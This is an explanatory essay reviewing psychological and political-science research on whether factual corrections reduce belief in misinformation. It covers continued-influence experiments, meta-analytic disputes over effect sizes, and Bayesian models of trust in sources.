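# Whether Facts Correct False Beliefs, and How Much the Social Setting Matters

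## What a correction is and how its effect is measured

Research on misinformation studies how people come to believe false claims and what, if anything, changes their minds. Psychologists, political scientists and communication scholars do most of it, and the field has grown quickly since the 2016 US presidential election and the COVID-19 pandemic. In the basic experiment, researchers tell people something false, tell some of them that it is false, then ask all of them what they believe. The practical question is whether accurate information is enough to correct a false belief, or whether the result depends on who supplies it and on what the believer's friends, party or community already think.

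### Terms

Misinformation is any false or misleading claim, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) explain that "misinformation" is usually the safer term because motives are hard to prove. They also show why the definition has to include misleading claims, with the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline. It accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the authorities were investigating. The headline suggested that the vaccine had caused the death, though no evidence at the time linked the two. Facebook users shared the article more than any other story between January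 and March 2021.

People can also form false beliefs without any misinformation, by misreading true reports or drawing the wrong conclusion from them. The review chapter *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020) treats the two problems separately because they may need different remedies.

A correction is a message that tells people a specific claim is false. It may only say so ("it is not true that arson caused the fire") or also explain why. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind a retraction and the second a refutation. A fact-check comes from someone who has investigated the claim, typically a journalist, and it may confirm the claim. A friend who comments "that's not true" under a post is making a correction but not a fact-check.

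### Four outcomes

Belief in a claim, attitude to the person or policy concerned, sharing and behaviour are separate outcomes, and a correction can change one of them without changing the others. Suppose a newspaper disproves a rumour that a town's mayor took a bribe. One resident stops believing the rumour but still thinks a little worse of the mayor. Another had passed it on without ever believing it. Both vote as they would have voted anyway.

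The evidence gives good reason to measure beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately. According to van der Linden and colleagues, misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller effects on attitudes, and small effects on intentions. Few studies of health misinformation measure real-world behaviour directly; many record intentions, such as a plan to get vaccinated. Corrections also affect beliefs more than attitudes. *Misinformation and Its Correction* reviews experiments in which corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but had little effect on their policy preferences or their opinions of politicians. Whether a withdrawn accusation still affects people's impression of the accused is unsettled. *Did he or didn't he?* cites studies that found such an effect and others that did not.

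People also sometimes share claims they know to be false, because they expect social rewards or find the claims interesting or entertaining. A correction aimed at belief can do little to stop them, since they never believed the claims.

### The three-group experiment

The standard experiment divides people at random into three groups. Everyone ends by rating how far they believe the claim, say from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Because chance alone decides who goes where, a sizeable difference between the group averages most likely comes from what the groups read. An invented example:

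| Group | Mean belief (0–100) |
|---|---|
| No false claim | 30 |
| False claim only | 70 |
| False claim, then correction | 45 |

The correction effect is how much lower belief is after a correction than after the false claim alone: 70 − 45 = 25 points. The persistence effect is how much belief remains after the correction, compared with never having met the claim: 45 − 30 = 15 points. The false claim had raised belief by 40 points, and the correction took back 25 of them. It worked, and it fell short. (Had the corrected group averaged more than 70, the correction would have backfired.)

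Studies use different scales, so researchers convert such differences into an effect size, d, by dividing them by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary around their average. With a standard deviation of 25, the correction effect is 25 / 25 = 1.0 and the persistence effect is 15 / 25 = 0.6. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a correction effect of 1.0 means that the average person in the corrected group believes the claim less strongly than about 84% of the uncorrected group. With a standard deviation of 12.5, the same 25-point difference would give a d of 2.0, so the same change in belief can produce a larger d in a sample of like-minded people than in a varied one.

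Studies of corrections need a group that never sees the false claim, because people can find a claim plausible, or think of it themselves, without being told it. A perfect correction would bring belief down to that group's level, which may be above zero. In one comparison in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, readers who never saw the critical information averaged 0.62 on a score for endorsing it, against 0.87 for readers who saw it without a correction. When a study uses a rumour already in wide circulation, most participants have heard it before the experiment starts, so the "no false claim" group has only not heard it again that day.

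Some experiments ask the same people for their belief at the start, after the false claim and after the correction. Chan and Albarracin (2025) apply the two effects to this design in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Of the experiments on scientific misinformation that they reviewed, 28% measured both effects, 45% only the correction effect and 27% only persistence.

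Mixing the two effects has caused confusion. If one counts persistence as negative and averages it with the correction effect, the example above gives (1.0 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.2, which makes the correction look nearly useless. Chan and Albarracin combined the effects in roughly this way in a 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) and concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were, on average, not successful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced that conclusion to this way of combining the effects. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares it to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet did nothing. Chan and Albarracin reply that they wanted to know whether the correction beats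 the false claim overall, and that they never suggested corrections had no effect. That is a fair question, but a zero on their combined scale means that a correction removed as much as it left behind, and readers can easily mistake that for no effect.

### The warehouse fire

People can go on reasoning from a false claim even when they have read the correction and remember it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The classic demonstration is a set of experiments that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan published in 1994, using an earlier story by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow about a warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert's 1993 conference paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gives the text of the story and the results of two of the experiments.

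In the first of them, 61 students read thirteen short messages about the investigation. The fire captain suspected a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. A police investigator then reported that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages mentioned thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. In the eleventh message, one group learned from the same investigator that the closet had been empty. A comparison group read instead that two injured firefighters had left hospital. The remaining students read from the start that the closet was empty, and their messages mentioned paint and gas cylinders only as goods on sale in a shop across the street.

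After a ten-minute distraction, the students answered questions, ten of which required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. Students who had seen no correction gave an average of 3.88 answers that fitted the paint-and-gas story. Students who had seen the correction gave 3.40, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Those who had read only about the shop gave 1.13. The correction effect was therefore close to zero and the persistence effect was large, although 80% of the corrected students could recall the correction.

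The same experiment shows how much the measured effect can depend on the wording of a question. When the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas. Yet nearly two thirds of all the students had mentioned those materials in their answers without saying they were absent. A survey question such as "do you believe X?" can therefore miss an influence that appears when people reason about the event.

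The general result holds up better than its details. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) reran the fire story online with 78 American adults. In their first experiment, a plain correction reduced references to the paint and gas, compared with no correction. Across the literature, they find that people who read a correction still refer to the false claim more than people who never saw the claim, but usually less than people who saw it without a correction.

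Readers in these experiments have no stake in the warehouse story. It is fictional and involves no party or religion, and the same investigator makes and withdraws the claim, so they have little reason to prefer his first message to his second. Some of the belief that persists after the correction must therefore come from ordinary memory and reasoning rather than from distrust or group loyalty. With political misinformation, distrust and group loyalty also contribute. As *Misinformation and Its Correction* points out, the people most likely to correct a political falsehood are often the least likely to have spread it, so the believer hears the claim from one side and the correction from the other.

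### Why a corrected claim lingers

One explanation is based on the mental model, the picture of an event that a reader builds while reading. Paint and gas cylinders explain the smoke, the explosions and the fumes. A correction that removes them from the picture leaves those events unexplained, and readers tend to fall back on a cause they know to be doubtful rather than have none.

Johnson and Seifert tested this idea in a second experiment with 81 students. Some learned not only that the closet was empty but also that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and emptied steel drums, which pointed to arson. These students gave an average of 2.60 answers that fitted the paint-and-gas story, compared with 4.14 for students who had read only that the closet was empty and 2.10 for those who had heard of arson but never of paint in the closet. Learning of another cause thus closed most of the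 gap between the last two groups. However, students who had the arson evidence still made direct mentions of the paint and gas about as often as students who had seen no correction. The data from the online rerun could not show whether the arson evidence worked better than a plain correction.

The other explanation concerns retrieval. The false claim and the correction both stay in memory, but a question about the explosions brings the claim to mind automatically, while recalling that it was false takes effort. People who can recite the correction when asked for it may therefore still not think of it when they answer such a question. Ecker and colleagues cite evidence consistent with this. Continued influence grows with repeated exposure to the false claim, with time before the test, and with age, all of which make a claim more familiar or a correction harder to recollect. But familiarity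 cannot fully explain continued influence. In the first fire experiment, 80% of the students who had read about the shop remembered what it sold, yet they hardly used the information, because goods across the street could not explain a fire in a closet.

The two explanations are compatible, and the most direct test so far favours the mental model but does not rule out retrieval. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) had 435 people read a report about a company accused of dumping chemicals into a town's water, followed by a retraction. The accusation and the retraction each came from either a reputable journalist or a blogger of low credibility. Some participants learned the source just before each statement, and others only afterwards, though still well before the final test. Credibility made a difference only for those who knew the source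 in advance. If continued influence depended only on what people retrieve at the end, learning the source late should have mattered too. The researchers also measured how each reader understood the event right after the retraction, and the more the accusation remained in that understanding, the more the reader relied on it later. Among readers who knew the sources in advance, the understanding they had formed before the retraction also continued to affect their judgements, which suggests that the correction added a second version of events without erasing the first.

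### The old assumption and three rival positions

For decades, science communicators relied on what Ecker and colleagues call the information deficit model, which holds that people have false beliefs because they lack or misunderstand the facts, so a clear and thorough explanation should correct them. The model is still current among scientists. *Scientists' deficit perception of the public impedes their behavioral intentions to correct misinformation* identifies it as a possible reason why some scientists hold back from relational approaches to correction, which go beyond transmitting knowledge.

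The model does not fully explain why people err. Some people reject vaccination even though they know that scientists support it, and the students in Michigan had the right information about the closet but still reasoned from the wrong information. A lack of facts can still be one of several causes of error, and supplying them can remove a good part of a false belief, as in the example where a correction took back 25 points out of 40. Researchers disagree about how large that part is and what determines it.

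One view is that people give up false beliefs when they meet good evidence that addresses what they actually think, and that corrections have less effect than hoped mainly because they offer too little evidence, address the wrong point or never reach the believer. A second view is that trust in the source matters most, because hardly anyone can check most claims for themselves and everyone has to rely on who is speaking. The third view is that group identity matters most. People weigh evidence in ways that keep them in agreement with their groups, and they will resist even a well-argued correction if accepting it would put them at odds with their own side.

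## The case that facts change beliefs

Ethan Porter, Thomas Wood and Alexander Coppock, three American political scientists, hold that accurate information shifts the beliefs of people in every political camp, including those who would rather it were false. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues from a series of randomised trials that supporters of both American parties change their minds in roughly the same way in response to information. In a draft of the book, he describes everyone as "updating their views in the same direction by about the same amount".

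The claim is that facts reduce false beliefs, which can still leave many people misinformed. The National Press Foundation's *The Truth About Fact Checking* gives Porter's answer to the objection that plenty of Americans still believe someone stole the 2020 election from Donald Trump, although journalists, courts and Republican politicians have rejected the idea. Without fact-checks, Porter says, "far more people would believe that than do now". Wood adds that fewer Americans than before believe that Barack Obama was born in Kenya or that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Those declines fit the claim but prove little, since people may have lost interest in old rumours. Nobody can observe an America without fact-checks to test Porter's answer, so the case has to rest on experiments.

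### Parallel updating

Suppose an opposition party claims that crime in a city doubled last year, while police figures show that it fell slightly. Before they see the figures, opposition supporters rate their belief in the claim at 70 out of 100, and government supporters rate theirs at 30. Both groups then read the figures. These invented numbers show three possible results:

| | Opposition supporters | Government supporters | Gap |
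|---|---|---|---|
| Before the figures | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| After: parallel updating | 58 | 18 | 40 |
| After: only one side moves | 70 | 18 | 52 |
| After: one side backfires | 75 | 18 | 57 |

Under parallel updating, both groups move down by 12 points, so the gap between the parties stays at 40 points. A pollster who interviewed them only afterwards would see that gap and might conclude that the figures had made no difference. Polarised opinion is therefore poor evidence that people ignore facts. To find out whether the figures had an effect, one has to compare people who saw them with similar people who did not.

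This also means that shared information will not bring the camps together, even when it corrects false beliefs. Often the camps hear different information. If opposition supporters hear only the claim and government supporters hear only the figures, the gap grows, although both groups respond in the same way to what they hear.

Coppock's (2016) doctoral dissertation bases this theory of persuasion on a Bayesian model. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the odds they give a claim by how probable the new evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose the police figures are half as probable if crime doubled as if it did not. Someone who thought it 70% likely that crime had doubled gave it odds of 7 to 3. Halving those gives 3.5 to 3, or 54%. Someone at 30% goes from 3 to 7 down to 1.5 to 7, or 18%. These drops of 16 and 12 points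 are close to parallel. But someone who was 95% sure drops only to about 90% on the same evidence, so firm believers can look stubborn even when they have no bias.

People can follow Bayes' rule and still use different likelihood ratios. A citizen who thinks the police would publish the same figures whatever had happened should use a ratio of one and leave their belief unchanged. Parallel updating is thus an empirical claim that people in different camps, on average, give roughly equal weight to the same information.

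The dissertation reports 20 survey experiments, some on convenience samples and some on nationally representative ones. People's views moved slightly in the direction of the information, whatever their background, initial beliefs or ideology, and in most cases the change lasted at least ten days. These experiments concern political opinions; Coppock opens the book with an op-ed about a flat tax. Porter and Wood mostly study whether people believe a particular false claim, which is a narrower question.

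The theory is about information, but persuasive messages can also contain endorsements. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compared the two during the COVID-19 pandemic and reported backlash as well as parallel persuasion. Coppock, one of the theory's main defenders, therefore accepts that some messages can push people's views in the opposite direction.

### Fact-checks in four countries

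Most earlier experiments on fact-checking took place in a single country, usually in North America, Europe or Australia. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, ran theirs simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They evaluated 22 fact-checks, two in all four countries and the other twenty in one country each, for a total of 28 experiments.

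George Washington University's *New International Study Shows Fact Checks Significantly Reduce Belief in Misinformation* (2021) describes an experiment run with fact-checking organisations in each country studied, including Full Fact in Britain and Africa Check in Nigeria and South Africa. The topics included COVID-19, local politics, crime and the economy. The researchers randomly chose which participants saw a fact-check, then asked participants about their factual beliefs immediately and again about two weeks later. The polling companies Ipsos MORI and YouGov collected the answers in September and October 2020. Full Fact, which has an obvious interest in the result, initiated the study.

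The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, or about 15% of the scale's four-point range. Most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later. Seeing the misinformation raised belief by less than 0.07 points.

Together, the two numbers imply that people who read a fact-check ended up at least half a point below those who had seen neither the false claim nor the correction. In the warehouse-fire experiments, corrected readers stayed well above the comparison group. The results differ because nobody had heard of the warehouse before the experiment, whereas Porter and Wood used claims already in circulation, which many participants will have met and half believed. One more exposure added little, and the fact-check could reduce the belief people had brought with them. The result shows that real fact-checks can reduce belief by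 more than the experimenter's single exposure raised it, but it does not rule out a lingering effect of the false claim.

Participants' accuracy generally improved whatever their political affiliation, even on politically salient topics. This part of the result matters most for parallel updating, because a theory of group loyalty would predict improvement mainly among people whose side the correction favoured.

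Researchers have since looked for harder cases. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* reports experiments, some conducted in Russia during the war, that tested fact-checks of pro-Kremlin claims. If corrections ever make people defend a cherished belief, they should do so there, but the fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims. Participants' views of the war did not change, although the researchers had set out to test whether more corrective evidence would shift them.

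*Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?* reports a 2026 experiment with Chinese university students. After a fact-check, the share who believed a false story fell from 25.1% to 17.7%, the share who disbelieved it rose from 43.1% to 65.4%, and the undecided share fell from 31.8% to 16.9%. Students who saw no fact-check changed little. In net terms, about two thirds of the new disbelief came from undecided students, and the share of believers fell by less than a third. A correction can therefore have a large average effect even when most believers keep their belief. University students are unusually educated, so these proportions may not hold for other groups.

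The word "parallel" fits the evidence from American elections less well. During the last two months of the 2020 campaign, Wood, Coppock, Porter and other colleagues ran eight panel experiments, in which researchers question the same people more than once. Fact-checks reliably made beliefs more accurate, and the gains faded with time without vanishing. But the researchers also found "important partisan asymmetries". The results are consistent with Coppock's claim that people move in the same direction, but his stronger claim, that they move by about the same amount, is an approximation that failed in his own experiments.

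### Invented claims and real ones

Three years before the four-country study, Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 studies of attempts to correct misinformation. They measured the effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 when a correction makes no difference and approaches 1 as it comes to determine belief completely. For two groups of equal size, one can convert it with the formula d = 2r / √(1 − r²). These are their averages, with the conversions added:

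| Type of misinformation | r | d (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | .35 | 0.75 |
| Constructed for the experiment | .48 | 1.09 |
| Real-world | .14 | 0.28 |
| Health | .27 | 0.56 |
| Marketing | .18 | 0.37 |
| Politics | .15 | 0.30 |

The overall average of r = .35 is higher than the average for health, marketing or politics, so studies on other subjects must have raised it. Constructed claims are the likely reason. The overall figure lies about three fifths of the way from the real-world average of .14 to the constructed average, which suggests that constructed claims carry more than half the weight. For a rumour about a vaccine or a candidate, .14 is a better starting estimate of a correction's effect than .35.

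There are two possible reasons why real claims are so much harder to correct than fictional ones. A participant who learns about a fictional fire has held the belief for ten minutes, on the strength of one message, and will never hear it again, while someone who believes a real rumour may have held it for years and heard it from many people. Bayes' rule predicts a smaller change in the second case even if both people are perfectly impartial, just as the 95% believer above moved less than the 70% one. The other possible reason is that real rumours are more likely to matter to a person's party or friends. Either could explain the gap, and the averages cannot separate their effects. The low figure for politics is ambiguous in the same way, since political claims are both more partisan and more often repeated than most.

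The gap shows that laboratory studies overstate how well corrections work, but corrections still reduce belief outside the laboratory, where the average effect is .14. The four-country result may be larger than that average. If individual answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, a fall of 0.59 points would be a d of about 0.5, compared with 0.28 for Walter and Murphy's real-world studies. One reason could be that professional fact-checkers, who have already assembled their evidence, write better corrections than most experimenters.

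### The dispute over science misinformation

For two years, science seemed to be a major exception, a subject on which corrections did little to change false beliefs. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), Chan and Albarracin pooled 205 effect sizes from 74 reports, with 60,861 participants, on corrections of false claims like the one that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. The average effect was d = 0.19, too small to distinguish from chance. They later found mistakes in their coding, and the corrected analysis, with 245 effect sizes from 75 studies, lowered the average to 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26.

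Both are averages of the kind that Simmons criticised in June 2025 and Butler and colleagues in October of that year, with persistence counted as negative. A little algebra shows what such an average measures. Call the mean belief of people who never saw the claim C, that of people who saw only the false claim M, and that of corrected people K. When an experiment measures both effects, the combined score is

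½ × [(M − K) − (K − C)] / SD = [(M + C) / 2 − K] / SD

where SD is the standard deviation. The term (M + C) / 2 is the point halfway between the misinformed and the uninformed. The score is therefore the distance between the corrected group and that halfway point. In the invented experiment with averages of 30, 70 and 45, the halfway point is 50, the corrected group is 5 points better than that, and 5 / 25 gives the 0.2 that made the correction look so feeble.

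Such a score can even rank corrections in the wrong order. If a more convincing falsehood raised belief from 30 to 90 and a correction brought it back to 60, the correction would remove 30 points, more than the 25 in the first experiment. But it would score zero, because 60 is halfway between 30 and 90.

In the real dataset, most experiments measured only correction or only persistence, so the average depends on how many studies of each kind it includes. Simmons separated the two effects and found 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence, both clearly different from zero. With equal numbers of each kind of study, the combined average would have been about 0.045 instead of 0.11, so more than half of the published figure comes from having more correction studies than persistence studies.

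Chan and Albarracin now put the correction effect alone at 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. Simmons's higher figure comes from a different way of handling several results from the same study. An effect of 0.39 is modest but not null. If answers follow a bell curve, the average corrected person believes the claim less strongly than about 65% of uncorrected people.

They still defend their method, however, and their interest in whether correction beats misinformation overall is only one of their reasons. Another is practical. Their preregistered aim was to find when corrections do better or worse, and pooling let them use every experiment, including the majority that measured only one effect. This explains why they pooled, but the pooled average still does not measure whether corrections work.

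Chan and Albarracin also considered publication bias, which researchers look for with a funnel plot of each study's effect size against its precision. If journals publish everything, small, imprecise studies scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Having fewer studies on one side suggests that some results went unpublished. They found that weak and negative results were missing from the correction effects, and that results showing little persistence of misinformation were missing from the persistence effects. They suspect that people who study correction avoid publishing corrections that failed, and that people who study persistence avoid publishing cases where the false belief went away. When they combined the two sets, with the persistence effects reversed, the plot became more symmetrical.

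If they are right, the true correction effect is smaller than 0.39, but the true persistence effect is also smaller than it appears. Combining two sets of studies with opposite gaps can produce a symmetrical plot because the gaps offset each other, but the missing results are still missing. The combined average also still measures distance from the halfway point, however balanced the plot is. The argument is a good reason to treat 0.39 as an upper estimate, but not to replace it with 0.11.

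Even the combined average is less certain than it seemed. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reanalysed the data for the Institute for Replication and found that the effect became statistically significant under other meta-analytic methods. They also found no sign of publication bias in one of their tests.

The two sides also disagree about how far the original conclusion misled people. Butler and colleagues examined 52 papers that cite the meta-analysis and counted 18 that used it as evidence that corrections of science misinformation do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracin went through the same 52 and could confirm only six. Much of the difference comes from the word "debunking", which Chan and Albarracin use for the combined score. They use "correction" for the simple reduction in belief, so they do not count a paper that said debunking was ineffective.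 One of the papers they left out for this reason states that debunking false information is "rarely effective at best". Few readers will take that to mean that the average correction removes only about half of the effect.

Chan and Albarracin are more convincing when they say that a small correction is still a problem if the misinformation persists, and that a slight fall in belief may be too little to change attitudes or behaviour. They also observe that social psychologists tend to report persistence effects, while cognitive psychologists tend to report correction effects. About 81% of the effect sizes they took from papers by two of their critics were correction effects. Someone who reads only one of these traditions will be too optimistic or too pessimistic about how well corrections work.

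Simmons warns against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the studies behind them differ so much and some may be unsound. The average also depends on which studies are included. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan, Albarracin and others in 2017, which covered misinformation more generally, gave correction effects between 1.14 and 1.33, about three times the figure for science. In all the reanalysis, people who read a correction of a false scientific claim still believe the claim less than people who do not.

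### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories should be a hard test because a believer can treat any official denial as part of the plot. In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Lukasz Stasielowicz, a psychologist at the University of Salzburg, pooled 273 effect sizes from 56 samples totaling 27,996 people. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports an average effect of 0.16. If belief scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received an intervention believed less strongly than about 56% of those who did not.

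Besides corrections, this average includes interventions that taught general scepticism or used ridicule without addressing a specific claim. Some interventions worked quite well, others barely changed beliefs, and a few seemed to strengthen them. Interventions that checked the dates, timelines and numbers in specific claims tended to do better than general appeals to be sceptical. Effects were also larger when the arguments addressed the beliefs that the questionnaire measured. For example, rebutting myths about vaccines lowers belief in vaccine conspiracies but probably does little to change beliefs about government surveillance.

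That pattern supports the idea that facts matter. If people gave up conspiracy beliefs mainly because an intervention put them in a cautious or cooperative mood, the subject of the arguments should make little difference. The pattern also shows that the benefit is narrow, since a person who drops one false claim keeps any habit of mind that made it attractive.

An earlier review reached a different conclusion. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023) covered 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that most interventions had failed. The best results came from teaching critical thinking or encouraging an analytical frame of mind. Stasielowicz's evidence carries more weight because he had more than three times as many participants and used a formal model to combine the results. Still, the category of general scepticism can include treatments as different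 as a course in critical thinking and a one-line reminder to be sceptical.

Results also varied somewhat with the audience. Interventions worked better on students, younger people, and samples with fewer college graduates. They also worked slightly better where initial belief was moderate or high, possibly because people who hardly believe a theory have little room to believe it less. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in many other ways, so they suggest causes but don't establish them.

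### Which corrections work best

The most consistent finding about the content of corrections is that giving reasons helps. According to van der Linden and colleagues, debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong. In Chan and Albarracin's meta-analysis, detailed corrections were associated with larger effects, a finding that does not depend on how one interprets their average effect. Stasielowicz found that supplying another explanation for the events also helps to correct conspiracy beliefs. Walter and Murphy found an average of r = .55 for corrections that appeal to coherence, which explain the events without the false claim. Johnson and Seifert's students relied less on the paint and gas once they had evidence of arson.

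Timing may also matter. In Walter and Murphy's data, rebuttals given after the misinformation had an average effect of r = .38, compared with r = .16 for forewarnings.

Many other features of a correction seem to make little difference. Van der Linden and colleagues cite experiments in which corrections worked equally well regardless of whether their tone was uncivil, affirming or neutral, and whether they appeared to come from an algorithm or another user. Corrections also worked when placed among a social media platform's "related articles". Fact-checkers therefore have more to gain from improving the explanation than from adjusting the tone.

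The value of detail bears on whether corrections work through facts or through trust. A bare "that is false" gives readers only the speaker's word, while an explanation gives them something to examine. If examination played no part in belief, adding the explanation should not help. A defender of the trust view could answer that detail works as a sign of competence, much as a confident doctor's technical vocabulary reassures patients who cannot follow it. Comparisons between published studies cannot separate these two possibilities. An experimenter would have to compare a good explanation with an equally long and confident one that proves nothing.

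### Forced attention and eager participants

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers showed participants the correction. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, which used this design in June and July 2021, is typical. Participants in the correction condition saw the false claim, then the correction, then the questions, all in one trial of the survey. Outside a survey, people may see a false claim and never see the fact-check.

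An experiment of this sort measures the effect of receiving a correction, not of publishing one. Suppose a fact-check lowers belief by 0.59 points among believers who read it, but only one believer in twenty does. Average belief among all believers then falls by 0.03 points, too little for a poll to detect. Those who seek out the fact-check may also be the ones who already had doubts. Porter does not dispute the problem and says that more people need to read fact-checks. Wood and his colleagues suggest that differences between personality types and cognitive styles in the 2020 election experiments may also reflect how much attention people paid. If so, some participants who appeared to resist the facts had not read them.

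Another meta-analysis, by Walter and colleagues in 2020, is less favorable to the position. According to a passage that Chan and Albarracin reproduce from a paper citing them, it found that fact-checking has weak effects on beliefs, and that these become negligible as the study design comes closer to the way people meet fact-checks in real life. This is consistent with the gap between constructed and real claims. The large effects in controlled surveys are therefore best read as showing what a correction can do under good conditions.

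Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who reads a false claim, then a correction, then a question about the claim can easily guess the study's purpose. Stasielowicz rated a significant share of the conspiracy studies as having a high risk of bias, largely for this reason. Demand effects are a particular problem for evidence of parallel updating, because a wish to please would move both camps in the same direction by similar amounts, as the theory predicts.

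Several results are hard to explain as participants trying to please the researchers. In the four-country study, the misinformation barely changed anyone's beliefs, so participants did not simply adopt whatever they were shown, though they may have sensed which message the researchers endorsed. Most of the effects were still present two weeks later. To please the researchers by then, participants would have had to remember the right answer, which is part of what a fact-check is meant to help them do. The best evidence is that fact-checks of pro-Kremlin claims changed what people believed about those claims but not their views of the war, and that the effects on attitudes in the American experiments were minuscule. Participants who only wanted to please could have changed their stated attitudes as well as their stated beliefs.

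## The case that trust in the messenger decides

Few people can check for themselves whether a vaccine causes autism or how many refugees applied for asylum last year, so most take someone's word for it. A correction is another claim they have to take on trust. Even when it cites figures, hardly anyone looks them up, and those who do still have to trust whoever collected them. If this view is right, a correction should persuade believers mainly when they trust the messenger.

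The educator and researcher Gillian Andrews, in *Fact-checking requires more than facts*, argues that creationists and conspiracy theorists have standards of evidence but rely on different experts. In Andrews's view, people trust those who have treated them consistently in the past, and are also guided by what family and community say about outsiders. Andrews recalls a health campaign in South America that advised people to boil their water. The advice clashed with a local belief that certain illnesses call for cold rather than heat, and the few who followed it had little influence on their neighbours. Andrews also expects new fact-checking organisations to struggle because they have no visible history. The essay reports no experiment, but that expectation could be tested with one.

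### What a source's word is worth

Bayes' rule, which Coppock applies to information in general, also applies to testimony, where the evidence is that a particular source has called the claim false. Someone who is 80% sure of a false claim gives it odds of 4 to 1. How those odds change depends on how often they expect the source to call a claim false when it is true, compared with when it is false.

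| Believer's view of the source | Says "false" of false claims | Says "false" of true claims | New odds | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 10% | 4 × 10/90 = 0.44 | 31% |
| Little better than a coin toss | 55% | 45% | 4 × 45/55 = 3.27 | 77% |
| Tends to mislead | 40% | 60% | 4 × 60/40 = 6 | 86% |

All three believers have reasoned correctly. The correction made the last one more confident, which an observer could easily mistake for stubbornness or party loyalty. If this believer has made a mistake, it is in their opinion of the source.

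That opinion can change too, and a fact-checker can lose a reader's trust by correctly rejecting several of the reader's beliefs. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of a claim and thinks a new fact-checker is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or someone who guesses at random. The reader would then expect an expert to call the claim false with 20% probability, and a guesser to do so with 50% probability. Hearing "false" therefore lowers the reader's belief in the claim from 80% to 57%, but it also lowers the reader's belief that the fact-checker is an expert from 50% to 29%. If the same fact-checker then rejects another claim the reader is 80% sure of, the reader's belief in that claim falls only to 69%.

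Outside feedback can break this pattern. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports three experiments in which partisans repeatedly received messages from sources on both sides and could learn from feedback which sources were reliable. At first they relied more on information from their own side, especially if they strongly disliked the other party. With experience this bias shrank or reversed, and paying people for accuracy did not change how they learned. They learned less well when a source's reliability was more uncertain, as it usually is outside a laboratory, where people rarely find out for certain whether a fact-checker was right.

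### Bias is different from lying

A politician who always defends the party's policies will be right about its successes and wrong about its failures, a pattern that the word "unreliable" doesn't capture. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) therefore separates how much a source knows from how far its political leaning determines what it says. In the model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert answers at random, and a biased source supports whatever suits its side.

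Let e be the chance that the source is an expert and b the chance that bias determines its answer. For a source whose side would like the claim to be false, the chances that it says "false" are:

if the claim is false: (1 − b)(1 + e)/2 + b

if the claim is true: (1 − b)(1 − e)/2 + b

If a source's side wants the claim to be true, bias never leads the source to say "false", so the final b disappears from both lines. With e = 0.8 and b = 0.5, an opponent of the claim would deny it with probability 0.95 if it were false and 0.55 if it were true, so a denial lowers the same believer's belief from 80% to 70%. For a natural supporter, those probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05, and a denial lowers belief to 31%, the same as a denial from an impartial source with equal expertise.

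Under these formulas, bias alone cannot make a correction backfire, because whatever the values of e and b, the source is never more likely to say "false" when the claim is true than when it is false. At worst, a biased source's correction gives the listener no information. A believer reaches the 86% in the table above only if they think the source is wrong more often than chance, for example because it lies.

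People seldom seem to distrust a source so much that they take its claims as evidence for the opposite. *Is trust a zero-sum game?* reports three studies in which Republicans trusted a mainstream source less than Democrats did, but still trusted it more than a source opposed to the mainstream. Someone with that view has reason to discount the mainstream source's corrections, but no reason to believe the opposite of what it says.

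Young and de-Wit tested the model by having participants read conversations in which one character told another what a source had said about a government policy. Participants then estimated what the listener should believe, and the model predicted their answers well. People evidently understand how bias ought to affect trust, but they may not apply the same reasoning when their own party is involved.

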